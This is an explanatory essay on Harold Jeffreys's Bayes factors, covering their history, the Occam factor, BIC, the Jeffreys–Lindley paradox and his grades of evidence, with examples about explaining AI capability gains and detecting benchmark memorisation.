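# Jeffreys's Bayes factors as a way to judge rival explanations of AI capability gains

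## The question and Jeffreys's method

A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Harold Jeffreys (1891–1989), a Cambridge geophysicist, built a general method of scientific inference around that ratio. In his method, every hypothesis starts with some probability, and simpler laws start with more than complicated ones. The data then shift probability towards the hypotheses that predicted them better. Jeffreys also gave a fixed scale for interpreting the ratio, from barely worth mentioning to decisive. He took many of his examples from seismology and astronomy, but the mathematics doesn't depend on the subject, so the method can also be applied to the many rival explanations of AI capability gains.

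The recent speed of AI progress has several rival explanations. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score. According to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. Some people credit reasoning training, which teaches a model by trial and reward to write out long working before it answers. Others credit extra compute (more hardware for training and running models). Others think that AI now speeds up the research behind its own successors, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, set out to assess at the AI company Anthropic in October 2026. Some suspect the index itself, because scores can rise faster than general ability if benchmarks lean towards the programming and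 mathematics that companies train for.

Timing does little to separate these accounts. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that heavier use of trial-and-reward training, written-out reasoning and extra compute when answering all arrived within the same few months. The earlier analysis includes a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of a bent growth line over a straight one. But any of the four accounts could produce a bend, so that number does not help choose among them.

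To weigh the accounts by probability, an analyst has to pick an observation on which they differ and work out how probable each account makes it. An account gains support relative to its rival when it made the actual observation more probable than the rival did, even if both gave it a low probability.

### Odds before and after the evidence

Bayes's rule, written for two hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and data $D$, is

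$$\frac{P(H_1\mid D)}{P(H_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}\times\frac{P(D\mid H_1)}{P(D\mid H_2)}.$$

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, or how probable one hypothesis was relative to the other before the data. The second is the Bayes factor. Their product, on the left, is the posterior odds.

In an example with invented numbers, an analyst thinks the compute account twice as probable as the reasoning account, so the prior odds on reasoning training are 1 to 2. A laboratory then trains two models with equal compute but gives only one of them reasoning training, and only that model shows the jump in scores. Suppose this result had probability 0.8 under the reasoning account and 0.2 under the compute account. The Bayes factor is 4, and the posterior odds on reasoning training are 2 to 1. A more sceptical colleague who began at 1 to 20 would end at 1 to 5 after the same experiment.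 The two agree about the strength of the evidence but reach different conclusions because their prior odds differ, so it is a mistake, and a very common one, to read a Bayes factor of 4 as "four times more likely to be true". Odds of 2 to 1 also amount to a probability of two thirds only if these two accounts are the only possible ones.

The example cheated by stipulating 0.8 and 0.2. Real hypotheses usually contain unknown quantities. The claim that reasoning training raised the rate of progress leaves open by how much, and the data are more probable under some values than under others. Jeffreys's method therefore requires a parameter prior, the distribution that a hypothesis places on its own unknown quantities before the data. Averaging the probability of the data over that distribution gives the marginal likelihood:

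$$P(D\mid H)=\int P(D\mid\theta,H)\,\pi(\theta\mid H)\,d\theta,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the unknown quantities and $\pi$ for the parameter prior. The Bayes factor is a ratio of two marginal likelihoods. (The word "prior" is doing two jobs here. Prior odds compare whole hypotheses, while a parameter prior lives inside one of them.)

Wagenmakers and Matzke (2024), in *Bayesian Inference From The Ground Up*, explain the calculation with twelve zombies, all of them hungry. Suppose instead that twelve AI models get reasoning training and all twelve improve on some test. If such training always helps, this result has probability 1. The rival hypothesis is that training helps with some fixed but unknown probability $\theta$, with every value from 0 to 1 equally probable beforehand. Its marginal likelihood is $\int_0^1\theta^{12}\,d\theta=1/13$, so the Bayes factor is 13 in favour of "always".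 If even one model had failed to improve, the Bayes factor would have been zero.

Taking the cases one at a time gives the same 1/13. Under the unknown-chance hypothesis, the first success has probability 1/2, the second has probability 2/3 given the first, the third has probability 3/4 given the first two, and so on up to 12/13. The product of these is 1/13. A marginal likelihood is therefore the product of a series of forecast probabilities, each based on the data that came before.

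This makes the marginal likelihood similar to held-out prediction, which judges a hypothesis by its forecasts of data not used to fit it. Epoch AI used held-out prediction in 2026. It fitted eight candidate growth curves to the early part of each data series, measured their errors on later points, then extended the early part by one observation and repeated the process. The two methods differ in how they treat the earliest data. A marginal likelihood includes the first forecast, which is based only on the hypothesis's parameter prior. Held-out prediction scores only forecasts made after an initial fit, and Epoch AI fitted its curves by least squares, which uses no parameter prior.

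### Why general laws stayed improbable

Jeffreys developed his method in response to an old problem in probability theory. Suppose a class has $N$ members, of which an unknown number $r$ have some property. Pierre-Simon Laplace's theory of sampling assigns each value of $r$ from 0 to $N$ the same probability, $1/(N+1)$. If we then draw $n$ members and all of them have the property, how probable is the general law that all $N$ do?

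The chance of drawing such a sample is proportional to $\binom{r}{n}$, the number of ways to pick $n$ members from the $r$ that have the property. Since the prior is the same for every $r$, it cancels, and

$$P(r=N\mid \text{sample})=\frac{\binom{N}{n}}{\sum_{r=n}^{N}\binom{r}{n}}=\frac{\binom{N}{n}}{\binom{N+1}{n+1}}=\frac{n+1}{N+1}.$$

This probability is roughly the fraction of the class already inspected. Jeffreys's illustration was a naturalist who has seen one in a thousand of the feathered animals in England, all of them with beaks. On Laplace's assumption, the probability that all feathered animals in England have beaks is about one in a thousand. For an unlimited class it is zero, no matter how many cases have been seen without an exception. Yet the same assumption gives the next case a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$, so the naturalist should be nearly certain that the next bird has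 a beak, but also that some bird does not.

The philosopher C. D. Broad brought this result to general notice in 1918, though mathematicians had derived it as early as 1799. Jeffreys argued that it is too pessimistic to count as proper caution, even though universal claims do sometimes fail. By the same formula, after $n$ unbroken successes there is an even chance that the next $n+1$ cases contain an exception. About half of all laws that people have inferred from unbroken samples should therefore have failed by the time the sample had slightly more than doubled, and this does not happen. Even "all swans are white", the stock example of a failed induction, must have held for millions more swans before anyone reported a black one from Australia. The problem was the prior, which Jeffreys called "a denial without evidence that there are any general laws" (quoted by Wagenmakers and Matzke).

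### From Wrinch and Jeffreys to *Theory of Probability*

The repair took about twenty years. The first step came in 1919, when Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch, then a lecturer at University College London, published *On Some Aspects of the Theory of Probability*. They rejected attempts to define probability as a frequency, and took it as a basic notion that always relates a proposition to some data. One of their complaints was that a frequency has no meaning for singular events, such as whether the solar system formed when a large star passed close to the sun. The AI dispute also concerns a singular event. There has been only one history of AI since 2024, so nobody can count how often reasoning training was the cause across many such histories.

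In 1921 they published Bayes's rule in its odds form, which was new at the time, and with it an answer to Broad. The law itself should receive a lump of prior probability, and that lump should not shrink as the class grows. (Which laws deserve the larger lumps is the business of their simplicity postulate, the proposal that simpler laws get higher prior probability.)

They did not turn the idea into a worked calculation. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane did so in a short paper of 1932, whose history Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, recovered. Haldane wrote down what statisticians now call a mixture prior. With probability $k$ the law holds exactly, and the remaining $1-k$ is spread smoothly over all the ways in which it might fail. If the spread is uniform, the probability of the law after $n$ cases without an exception is

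$$\frac{(n+1)k}{nk+1}.$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches 1, however small $k$ was. A law with an initial probability of 1 per cent rises to about 91 per cent after a thousand confirming cases, whereas Laplace's prior would have left it at zero for an unlimited class. Haldane also illustrated the device with a genetics problem in which the traits of a supposed family of seedlings are used to judge whether two genes sit on the same chromosome.

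Etz and Wagenmakers suggest that this paper may have prompted Jeffreys to develop his own tests. That is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. Jeffreys knew Haldane and acknowledged in 1977 that Haldane had made the point first, but Jeffreys was already struggling with a closely related prior in a 1931 book.

Jeffreys added a general procedure. *The Statistical Education of Harold Jeffreys* (Aldrich, 2005) describes how he produced a full-scale Bayesian treatment of statistics after a controversy in 1933 and 1934 with R. A. Fisher, the leading statistician of the day. His first tests appeared in *Some Tests of Significance, Treated by the Theory of Probability* (Jeffreys, 1935). One of them is used to judge, from samples of two populations, whether the same proportion of each population has some property. Jeffreys gave "no difference" a prior probability of one half and spread the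 other half uniformly over all pairs of proportions. The data can then count in favour of no difference, which Fisher's tests did not allow for. If exactly half of each sample has the property, the odds on equality rise by a factor of between five and six with samples of 100, and by a factor of about 56 with samples of 10,000.

In 1939, *Theory of Probability* extended the treatment to many standard problems. Jeffreys wrote $K$ for the central ratio. The statistician I. J. Good later called it the "Bayes factor" and credited it to Alan Turing, who had called it the "factor" in his wartime codebreaking.

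### What Jeffreys meant by "objective"

Jeffreys's approach is usually classed as "objective" Bayesian statistics, in the sense that a rule rather than personal opinion fixes the prior, so two people with the same data ought to reach the same number. Jeffreys saw probability as a relation between a proposition and a set of data, not as a physical fact, as he explains in a passage reproduced in MacTutor's *Harold Jeffreys on Probability*. It therefore changes whenever the data do. In *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2009) observe that Jeffreys's book always derives its priors from the mathematical form of the model and treats every example as if no particular information were available. They find this a little surprising in a physicist, who would often have had some.

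For whole hypotheses, Jeffreys's rule was that the alternatives stated in a question are equally probable when there is no further information. A probability of one half was a formal way to write "we do not know", and Jeffreys added that it expressed no opinion about how often such a hypothesis is true in any population. Where earlier knowledge made a hypothesis unlikely, he was willing to use unequal priors and demand stronger evidence before accepting it.

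In his 1935 paper, Jeffreys considered systematic differences between two measuring instruments. The answer depended on the largest difference thought possible beforehand, and no rule supplied that range. For two instruments that time the arrival of an earthquake wave, he proposed to get it from the theory of the instruments. He thought a rough value would do, because the range entered only through its logarithm. An analyst of AI progress has no comparable theory of how much reasoning training could raise a growth rate, and guesses might easily differ by a factor of ten.

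### The analyst's odds and the network's odds

Discussions of priors and simplicity in AI also use the word "odds" for two different things. Suppose engineers train a small neural network to add numbers. It might store the answers from its training examples, or it might learn a general procedure for addition. Random choices at the start of training influence which it does. If the engineers repeat the training a hundred times and get the general procedure in ninety of the runs, training favours that procedure by 9 to 1. These are the network's odds. Like the bias of a loaded die, they describe a physical process rather than an opinion, and one can estimate them by counting runs.

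The analyst's odds concern one finished network and depend on what the analyst knows about it. Before any test, odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the general procedure are reasonable, much as Haldane took prior odds from the number of chromosomes in a primrose. Suppose the analyst then tries sums that weren't in the training examples, and the network gets nearly all of them wrong. The analyst's odds shift heavily towards stored answers, but the network's odds stay at 9 to 1 because the training process hasn't changed.

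A variant of the network's odds comes closer to Bayes's rule in form. It relies on a hypothetical procedure that draws the network's internal settings at random, discards every draw that fails to fit the training examples, and counts which functions the remaining draws compute. Each function then has a prior share, among all the draws, and a posterior share, among those that remain. Whether ordinary training behaves like this procedure is an empirical question, and Jeffreys's arguments about how scientists should reason have no bearing on it.

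The two kinds of odds are easiest to confuse when the subject is simplicity. The claim that training tends to produce simple functions is about the network's odds, and repeated training runs could refute it. Giving simple explanations a higher prior probability is a policy for the analyst. Neither implies the other, and they can conflict. "It stored all the answers" is about as simple as an explanation of a network can be, but the function it attributes to the network is a long, patternless table.

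## How a Bayes factor penalises a flexible explanation

A simple explanation can beat a complicated one even when both start with the same prior probability, because the marginal likelihood averages how well a hypothesis fits the data across all its possible settings. A very adjustable hypothesis usually has some setting that fits well, but it also has many that fit badly and lower the average.

Suppose we compare two accounts of recent AI progress, which Epoch AI measured at 15 index points a year. Before the data were seen, the first account gave equal probability to every rate between 10 and 20, and the second gave equal probability to every rate between 0 and 100. (These ranges are invented.) If the measurement is accurate to within a point or so, both accounts can fit it equally well, because both ranges include the right value. But the second account gave rates near 15 only a tenth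 as much prior probability, so the Bayes factor is about 10 in favour of the first. This advantage depends on the first range having been set in advance, because narrowing a range to fit data already seen does not improve the prediction.

### The Occam factor

The same reasoning works for any hypothesis with one unknown quantity $\theta$, if the data pin it down well. Let the parameter prior be uniform over a range of width $W$. The probability of the data, plotted against $\theta$, forms a narrow peak at the best-fitting value $\hat\theta$. The area under a peak is roughly its height times its width $w$, and the prior density is $1/W$ throughout, so the marginal likelihood is

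$$P(D\mid H)\;\approx\;P(D\mid\hat\theta,H)\times\frac{w}{W}.$$

The first term measures the best fit the hypothesis can achieve. The second, the Occam factor, is $w$, the width of the range still plausible after seeing the data, divided by the width of the range allowed beforehand. It is named after Occam's razor, the advice to accept the simplest explanation that fits. For a bell-shaped peak, $w$ is $\sqrt{2\pi}$ (about 2.5) times the standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty.

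MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, applies this to the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One hypothesis is that each number comes from adding a fixed integer to the one before, and another is that each comes from a cubic formula. If the starting number and the added integer could each be anything from −50 to 50, the first hypothesis gives the sequence a probability of $1/101^2$, about one in ten thousand. The cubic has three fractional coefficients, each with a numerator from −50 to 50 and a denominator from 1 to 50. Only a few of the possible combinations produce the sequence, so the cubic hypothesis gives it a probability of about $2.5\times10^{-12}$. The Bayes factor is about forty million in favour of adding a fixed integer, although both rules can fit the sequence perfectly and MacKay gave them equal prior probabilities.

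The penalty depends on how tightly the data constrain each parameter, as well as on the number of parameters. In another of MacKay's examples, a picture shows a tree with a box sticking out on each side of the trunk, and the two visible parts have the same height and colour. Either one box stands behind the tree or two do. If there are two, the second box had to match the first in height (a 1 in 20 chance) and colour (1 in 16). The hidden edges of the boxes also had to fall somewhere behind the trunk, but about half the possible positions would do, so each of those parameters reduces the Bayes factor for two boxes by only a factor of 2. Multiplying these factors together gives about 1,000 to 1 in favour of a single box. A parameter that the data did not constrain at all would have $w=W$ and add no penalty.

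A Bayes factor penalises a flexible hypothesis because the probabilities that a hypothesis gives to all possible data sets must add up to 1. A hypothesis that could have fitted almost any data must spread that total over many outcomes, which leaves little for the one that happened.

### From the Occam factor to BIC

With $k$ parameters, the narrow peak becomes a hill in $k$ dimensions. Laplace's method approximates the hill by a bell shape, which gives

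$$\ln P(D\mid H)\approx \ln P(D\mid\hat\theta,H)+\ln\pi(\hat\theta\mid H)+\frac{k}{2}\ln 2\pi-\frac12\ln\det A.$$

The matrix $A$ measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves downwards at its peak. Each independent observation adds about the same amount of curvature, so with $n$ observations $A\approx nJ$, where $J$ is the curvature from one of them. The determinant of $nJ$ is $n^k\det J$, so the last term becomes $-\frac{k}{2}\ln n-\frac12\ln\det J$.

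As $n$ grows, the best-fit term and $\frac{k}{2}\ln n$ grow too, while everything else stays the same size. Dropping the constant terms leaves the approximation that Gideon Schwarz published in 1978:

$$\ln P(D\mid H)\approx\ln P(D\mid\hat\theta,H)-\frac{k}{2}\ln n.$$

This is BIC, the Bayesian information criterion. Software usually reports it multiplied by −2, so lower is better. The penalty of half the logarithm of $n$ per parameter is an Occam factor on a log scale, because each parameter's standard error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ while its prior width stays fixed.

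BIC can be calculated without choosing a parameter prior, which is largely why it is popular, but it does this by dropping the prior along with the other constants. Those constants cancel for a unit-information prior, which is a bell-shaped prior centred on the best fit and about as wide as the uncertainty from a single observation. For any other prior, BIC's estimate of the Bayes factor is off by some multiple, and more data won't remove the error. In *Bayes Factors*, Kass and Raftery (1995) therefore recommend BIC only as a rough approximation to the logarithm of the Bayes factor.

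It can also be unclear what counts as an observation. Ten thousand test questions generated from a hundred templates carry less information than ten thousand unrelated ones. *Prior based Bayesian information criterion* (2019) proposes a version of the criterion that restores the prior term and gives each parameter its own effective sample size. The approximation fails more seriously for neural networks, because their likelihood often lacks the single bell-shaped peak it relies on.

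### Haldane's seedlings

In 1932 Haldane considered whether two genes in a primrose lie on the same chromosome or on different ones, a problem small enough to calculate exactly. If they are on different chromosomes, half of the seedlings from a suitable cross should show a new combination of the parents' traits, called a cross-over. If they are on the same chromosome, the cross-over rate $\theta$ could be anything from 0 to 0.5, depending on how far apart they are. The plant has twelve pairs of chromosomes of similar size, so Haldane gave "different chromosomes" a prior probability of 11/12.

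He then supposed that 160 of 400 seedlings were cross-overs. The point hypothesis, $\theta=0.5$, gives that result a probability of

$$\binom{400}{160}\,0.5^{400}\approx1.29\times10^{-5}.$$

For the other hypothesis, Haldane averaged over a uniform prior from 0 to 0.5:

$$2\binom{400}{160}\int_0^{0.5}\theta^{160}(1-\theta)^{240}\,d\theta\approx\frac{2}{401}\approx0.0050.$$

The Bayes factor is about 386 in favour of a shared chromosome. Multiplying each probability by its prior gives $1.185\times10^{-5}$ for different chromosomes and $4.16\times10^{-4}$ for the same one, so the posterior probability of the point hypothesis is

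$$\frac{1.185\times10^{-5}}{1.185\times10^{-5}+4.16\times10^{-4}}\approx0.028.$$

(In the passage that Etz and Wagenmakers quote, Haldane has 4.56 instead of 4.16, evidently a slip, since only 4.16 leads to his answer.)

The factor of 386 is the fit multiplied by the penalty. With the cross-over rate at its best-fitting value, 0.4, the flexible hypothesis makes the data about 3,150 times as probable as the point hypothesis does. The penalty, or Occam factor, is about 0.12, since the standard error of 0.0245 corresponds to a peak about 0.061 wide in a prior range of 0.5. BIC would give a factor of only 157, partly because it cannot account for the cross-over rate's upper limit of one half.

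If exactly 200 of the 400 seedlings had been cross-overs, the same calculation would instead have favoured different chromosomes by a factor of 16. Under the shared-chromosome hypothesis, every count up to about 180 is nearly equally probable, at around half a per cent each, whereas the point hypothesis puts almost all its probability between 170 and 230, with about 4 per cent on 200.

### Has the model memorised the test?

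The same arithmetic applies to the common worry that an AI model does well on a benchmark because it saw the questions during training. In a hypothetical test, a laboratory rewrites every question, changing the wording and numbers but not the difficulty. It gives a model both versions of each question and keeps only the pairs in which the model solves exactly one. If the model has not memorised anything, the solved version should be the original half the time. If it has, the solved version is the original at some unknown rate $\theta$, and the analyst treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally probable before seeing the results.

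A uniform prior of this kind makes every possible count equally probable, at $1/(n+1)$ each. If the original wins $x$ of $n$ pairs, the Bayes factor in favour of "no memorisation" is therefore

$$B=(n+1)\binom{n}{x}\frac{1}{2^n}.$$

The table below gives results for three test sizes, with the original's win rate two standard errors above one half in each. The third column is the probability of the data under the best-fitting value of $\theta$ divided by their probability under $\theta=0.5$. The last column repeats the calculation for an alternative that allows only rates above one half, which is more sensible because memorising a question should not make it harder.

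| Pairs | Original wins | Advantage of best fit | Occam factor | Factor for "no memorisation" | Same, with only rates above ½ allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 7.5 | 0.12 | 1.1 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | 7.4 | 0.0125 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 501,000 | 7.4 | 0.00125 | 108 | 55 |

The advantage of the best fit hardly changes from row to row. The Occam factor falls tenfold each time, because a hundred times as many pairs makes the estimate ten times as precise. The Bayes factors in the fifth column range from barely worth mentioning to decisive on Jeffreys's scale. BIC gives 1.3, 13.5 and 135, which are about a quarter too high, and adding pairs does not reduce the percentage error.

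Restricting the alternative to rates above one half doubles its prior density where the data fall, which roughly halves each factor. This reverses the direction of the evidence in the first row, where sixty wins in a hundred slightly favour "no memorisation" under the first prior but favour memorisation by about 1.8 to 1 under the restricted one.

Large tests can still detect memorisation. If the original had won 5,200 of 10,000 pairs, four standard errors above half, the factor would be about 37 in favour of memorisation even with the uniform prior from 0 to 1. As a test gets bigger, a real effect of fixed size spans more standard errors, and the evidence for it soon outweighs the penalty.

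### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

A conventional significance test treats the three rows of the table alike. Its p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from one half if the true rate were exactly one half. At two standard errors, the p-value is about 0.05 whether there are a hundred pairs or a million, and many researchers would call all three results significant evidence against "no memorisation". The Bayes factor, however, supports "no memorisation" more strongly with each row. This conflict is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. For any fixed p-value, a large enough sample will produce a Bayes factor in favour of the hypothesis that the significance test rejects.

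The statistician Dennis Lindley made the conflict famous in 1957. Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, show that Jeffreys had derived and explained it repeatedly from 1935 onwards. (Lindley later admitted that he had attended Jeffreys's lectures in 1947 without fully appreciating the point.) Jeffreys's argument was short. Suppose that an effect is either zero or equally likely to be anywhere in a range of length $m$, and that the data give an estimate $a$ with standard error $s$. The factor in favour of zero is then approximately

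$$K=\frac{m}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,s}\exp\left(-\frac{a^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

The exponential depends only on how many standard errors separate the estimate from zero, as a significance test does. The term in front is the reciprocal of the Occam factor. Since $s$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, that term grows like $\sqrt n$, which explains the square root in Jeffreys's tests. Setting $m=1$, $s=0.0005$ and $a=0.001$ gives the 108 in the last row of the table.

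An estimate close to zero is expected if the effect is zero. If the effect could have been anywhere in a long range, an estimate so near zero is a strange coincidence, and it becomes stranger as the measurement becomes more precise. Jeffreys's advice was to "adopt the less remarkable coincidence" (quoted by Wagenmakers and Ly). No fixed number of standard errors can therefore serve as the threshold for a discovery. In a 1936 table, Jeffreys put the break-even point at 2.04 standard errors for 100 observations and 3.33 for 100,000. He thought the difference would seldom matter in practice, and told Fisher that they would disagree about a particular case only "once in a blue moon".

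This holds even without a parameter prior. Wagenmakers and Ly work out an example from I. J. Good in which a coin lands heads 8,517 times in 16,700 tosses (51 per cent). The p-value for a fair coin is just under 0.01. Yet if the only rival is a coin that lands heads 57 per cent of the time, the tosses favour the fair coin by a factor of more than $10^{50}$. A small p-value means that the data are unusual for a fair coin, not that any particular rival explains them better.

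With large data sets, a significance test and BIC can favour different models. Raftery's *Bayesian Model Selection in Social Research* (1995) describes a comparison of fathers' and sons' occupations in 16 countries, with 113,556 cases. A model in which all the countries share one pattern of social mobility accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation left by a crude baseline. Sixteen more parameters would make the fit perfect and raise the log-likelihood by 75. A significance test therefore rejects the common pattern, with a p-value of about $10^{-23}$. (Raftery gives $10^{-120}$, which doesn't match his own figures.) BIC prefers the common pattern because its penalty is 5.8 for each extra parameter, or 93 in all, which exceeds the gain of 75. The sociologists Grusky and Hauser had also kept the common pattern in their 1984 study of the data, despite the test result, because it made theoretical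 sense and the misfits were tiny.

Still, the benchmark example assumes that without memorisation the original wins exactly half the time, and more pairs would make this weakness worse. Rewriting a question almost always makes it a little easier or harder, so the true rate might be 0.49 or 0.51 with no memorisation. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, points out that an exact value is a fair stand-in for the real hypothesis only when the range of values that hypothesis allows is much narrower than the standard error. Particle physicists can often meet that condition, but a benchmark with a million pairs has a standard error of 0.0005, much smaller than a shift of 0.01 from rewriting. If "no memorisation" instead means a bell-shaped spread around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the factor of 108 drops to about 40 and would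 stay there if more pairs were added at the same win rate.

### Jeffreys's prior for an unknown effect

A win rate at least has natural limits at 0 and 1. Many other quantities do not. Suppose a laboratory trains several models with and without some new technique and wants to know whether the technique raises the average score. The true improvement could be any number, and the scatter between runs is unknown too. Jeffreys's solution was to measure the effect in units of the scatter, $\delta=\mu/\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the average improvement and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of a single measurement. He then gave $\delta$ a Cauchy prior,

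$$\pi(\delta)=\frac{1}{\pi(1+\delta^2)},$$

which is a bell-like curve centred on zero with very heavy tails. (The $\pi$ on the right is the ordinary number.) It puts half its probability on effects smaller than one standard deviation and still leaves a fair amount for very large ones.

The heavy tails matter when a few measurements agree closely. If three measurements agree almost perfectly on an improvement well away from zero, they should be overwhelming evidence of an effect. But with a normal prior on $\delta$ of standard deviation 1, the Bayes factor in favour of an effect can never exceed 4, however closely the three agree. The tails of a normal curve fall off so fast that the prior gives almost no probability to effects that are enormous relative to the scatter. The Cauchy curve falls off slowly enough to remove this limit.

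Jeffreys could not use a flat prior over all possible values, although that is a common choice for estimation. A flat curve over an infinite range has infinite area, so it is not a probability distribution, and statisticians call it improper. This does no harm in estimation, because the curve's height cancels out of the answer. But only one of the two hypotheses in a Bayes factor contains the curve, so the height does not cancel, and the analyst could produce any factor by choosing a different height.

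Using ever wider proper priors to approach the flat prior doesn't help either. The range $m$ is in the numerator of the formula for $K$, so as $m$ grows, the factor in favour of no effect grows without limit, whatever the data. In a test, a very wide prior amounts to a strong prediction that any effect will be huge, even though it can look modest. Jeffreys had noted in 1935 that if there were no limit on the possible difference between his two instruments, no number of observations would ever establish that they differ. The statistician Maurice Bartlett made the same point in a 1957 reply to Lindley and called the result a "silly answer". Christian Robert's *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) presents the paradox as a lesson about improper priors in testing as much as a dispute between schools of statistics.

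### Is the result arbitrary?

If the width of the parameter prior matters this much and nobody knows the right width, a critic can fairly ask what the Bayes factor measures. In *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, Lovric (2025) proves a theorem for normal data with a known standard deviation and a normal prior on the effect. Whenever the estimate lies more than one standard error from zero, priors narrower than some critical width give evidence for an effect, and wider ones give evidence against it. With 50 observations and an estimate two standard errors from zero, the critical width is 0.99 standard deviations. The Bayes factor in favour of no effect is 0.83 with a prior width of 0.8 and 1.47 with a width of 1.5.

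That reversal is a minor concern, because both numbers are close to 1 and neither analyst has learned much. For an estimate three standard errors from zero, the critical width with 50 observations is 12.7 standard deviations, which hardly anyone would choose. Lovric's large-sample example is more damaging. With 5,000 observations and an estimate 1.96 standard errors from zero, the factor for no effect rises 33-fold, from 0.62 at a width of 0.05 to 20.7 at a width of 2. Every width between those two may be defensible in some field.

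Jeffreys's own results could also depend on the prior range. In 1936 he examined a small unexplained drift in the orbit of Venus, 3.5 standard errors from zero in 12,319 observations. According to Wagenmakers and Ly, he found a factor of about 6 in favour of no real drift. The simple formula for $K$ gives that answer only if the prior range is nearly 7,000 standard errors. Applied to the same figures, the rule behind his table of break-even points gives about 5 to 1 in favour of a real drift.

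One reply is to agree on a default prior. If everyone uses the same one, nobody can pick a width to suit the conclusion, and readers learn what a given factor means. Jeffreys's Cauchy prior is one default, though Robert has objected that its scale has "no particular reason to be set to 1" (quoted by Lovric), and popular statistical software now uses 0.707. Raftery (1996) proposed a reference set of proper priors for cases with little prior information. But a default width isn't necessarily right for a given problem. In Lovric's example with 50 observations, the software default gives a factor of almost exactly 1, so a slightly different default would have tipped the result either way.

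*Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) offers a more radical default, a prior that makes the Bayes factor independent of the sample size $n$. This removes the paradox, but an estimate within one standard error of zero would then support "no effect" equally well whether it came from a hundred observations or a million. Bartlett had suggested a similar prior that narrows as the sample grows. Wagenmakers and Ly object that no amount of data could then establish that an effect is absent. Jeffreys had designed his tests largely so that data could establish this.

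Intrinsic Bayes factors, which James Berger and Luis Pericchi introduced in 1996, use the data to set the width of the prior. The analyst starts with an improper prior and uses just enough of the data to turn it into a proper distribution. The rest of the data then yield an ordinary Bayes factor, in which the improper prior's arbitrary height cancels. Because the choice of which data to use first is also arbitrary, the analyst repeats the calculation for every possible choice and averages the results. For a normal mean with known scatter, a single observation is enough to make the prior proper, and in large samples the procedure amounts to using a normal prior with twice the variance of one observation. The method leaves the analyst no discretion over the width, but it doesn't take into account how large effects in the field tend to be.

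The most useful reply is a sensitivity check, in which the analyst calculates the factor under each parameter prior that a reasonable colleague might choose and reports the whole range. Kass and Raftery call such checks both important and feasible. In the example of 5,100 wins in 10,000 pairs, suppose the win rate under memorisation can lie anywhere between one half and some ceiling. The factor for "no memorisation" is 5.5 with a ceiling of 1, 1.1 with a ceiling of 0.6, and 0.55 with a ceiling of 0.55. The last factor slightly favours memorisation, so 5,100 wins are inconclusive. With 5,200 wins, analysts who disagree about the ceiling would still agree that the evidence favours memorisation, because the same three ceilings give factors of about 75, 370 and 750 in its favour.

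## Jeffreys's grades of evidence

Jeffreys listed grades of evidence in an appendix to *Theory of Probability*. They give verbal labels to Bayes factors, and whether to call a factor of 75 or 750 strong is partly a question of wording. The grades measure evidence against a null hypothesis, the simpler hypothesis that some new effect is absent. His $K$ is the Bayes factor in favour of the null, so small values count against the null. If the prior odds are even, $K$ is also the posterior odds on the null.

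| Grade | $K$ | Factor against the null | Jeffreys's description | Probability that the null is false, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 1 | below 1 | null hypothesis supported | below 50% |
| 1 | 1 to $10^{-1/2}$ | 1 to 3.2 | not worth more than a bare mention | 50–76% |
| 2 | $10^{-1/2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | 3.2 to 10 | substantial | 76–91% |
| 3 | $10^{-1}$ to $10^{-3/2}$ | 10 to 32 | strong | 91–97% |
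| 4 | $10^{-3/2}$ to $10^{-2}$ | 32 to 100 | very strong | 97–99% |
| 5 | below $10^{-2}$ | above 100 | decisive | above 99% |

The labels make the evidence sound stronger than the last column shows. Even if the two hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, "strong" evidence can leave the null with a 1 in 11 chance of being true.

Jeffreys put everything that supports the null into a single grade. Later users apply his labels in both directions, and the earlier factor of 108 for "no memorisation" counts as decisive only under that later usage. In practice, decisive evidence for the null takes far more data than decisive evidence against it. With the uniform prior from 0 to 1, eleven straight wins for the original questions would be decisive evidence against "no memorisation", while decisive evidence for it would take about 15,700 pairs, split exactly evenly.

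### Where the cut-points came from

The cut-points are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, at every half power of ten. They are not based on any experiment or error rate. Robert and colleagues find no numerical calibration in the main text of the book, where Jeffreys only discusses whether $K$ is above or below 1. In the appendix he remarked that $K$ is not a physical magnitude and that nobody needs it very accurately. He saw no practical difference between odds of ten thousand to one and ten billion to one against a hypothesis.

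Jeffreys also didn't mean the grades to apply unadjusted to the best result of a search. Suppose an analyst tests twenty possible causes of a jump in scores, and one gets a factor of 15 against "no cause" while the others get factors near zero. If the twenty causes were equally probable beforehand, the factor for "one of these causes is real" is 15/20, which slightly favours "no cause". Jeffreys proposed correcting $K$ by the number of alternatives tested, or by its square. Robert and colleagues think he recognised the problem but didn't solve it correctly.

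Kass and Raftery later revised the scale, describing a factor of 1 to 3 as not worth more than a bare mention, 3 to 20 as positive, 20 to 150 as strong, and anything higher as very strong. They worked with twice the natural logarithm of the factor and put their boundaries at 2, 6 and 10, which correspond to factors of roughly 3, 20 and 150. A factor of 120 is decisive on Jeffreys's scale but only strong on theirs. Statlect's *Jeffreys scale* lists another version, which keeps roughly Jeffreys's numbers but uses different labels, ranging from "anecdotal" to "extreme".

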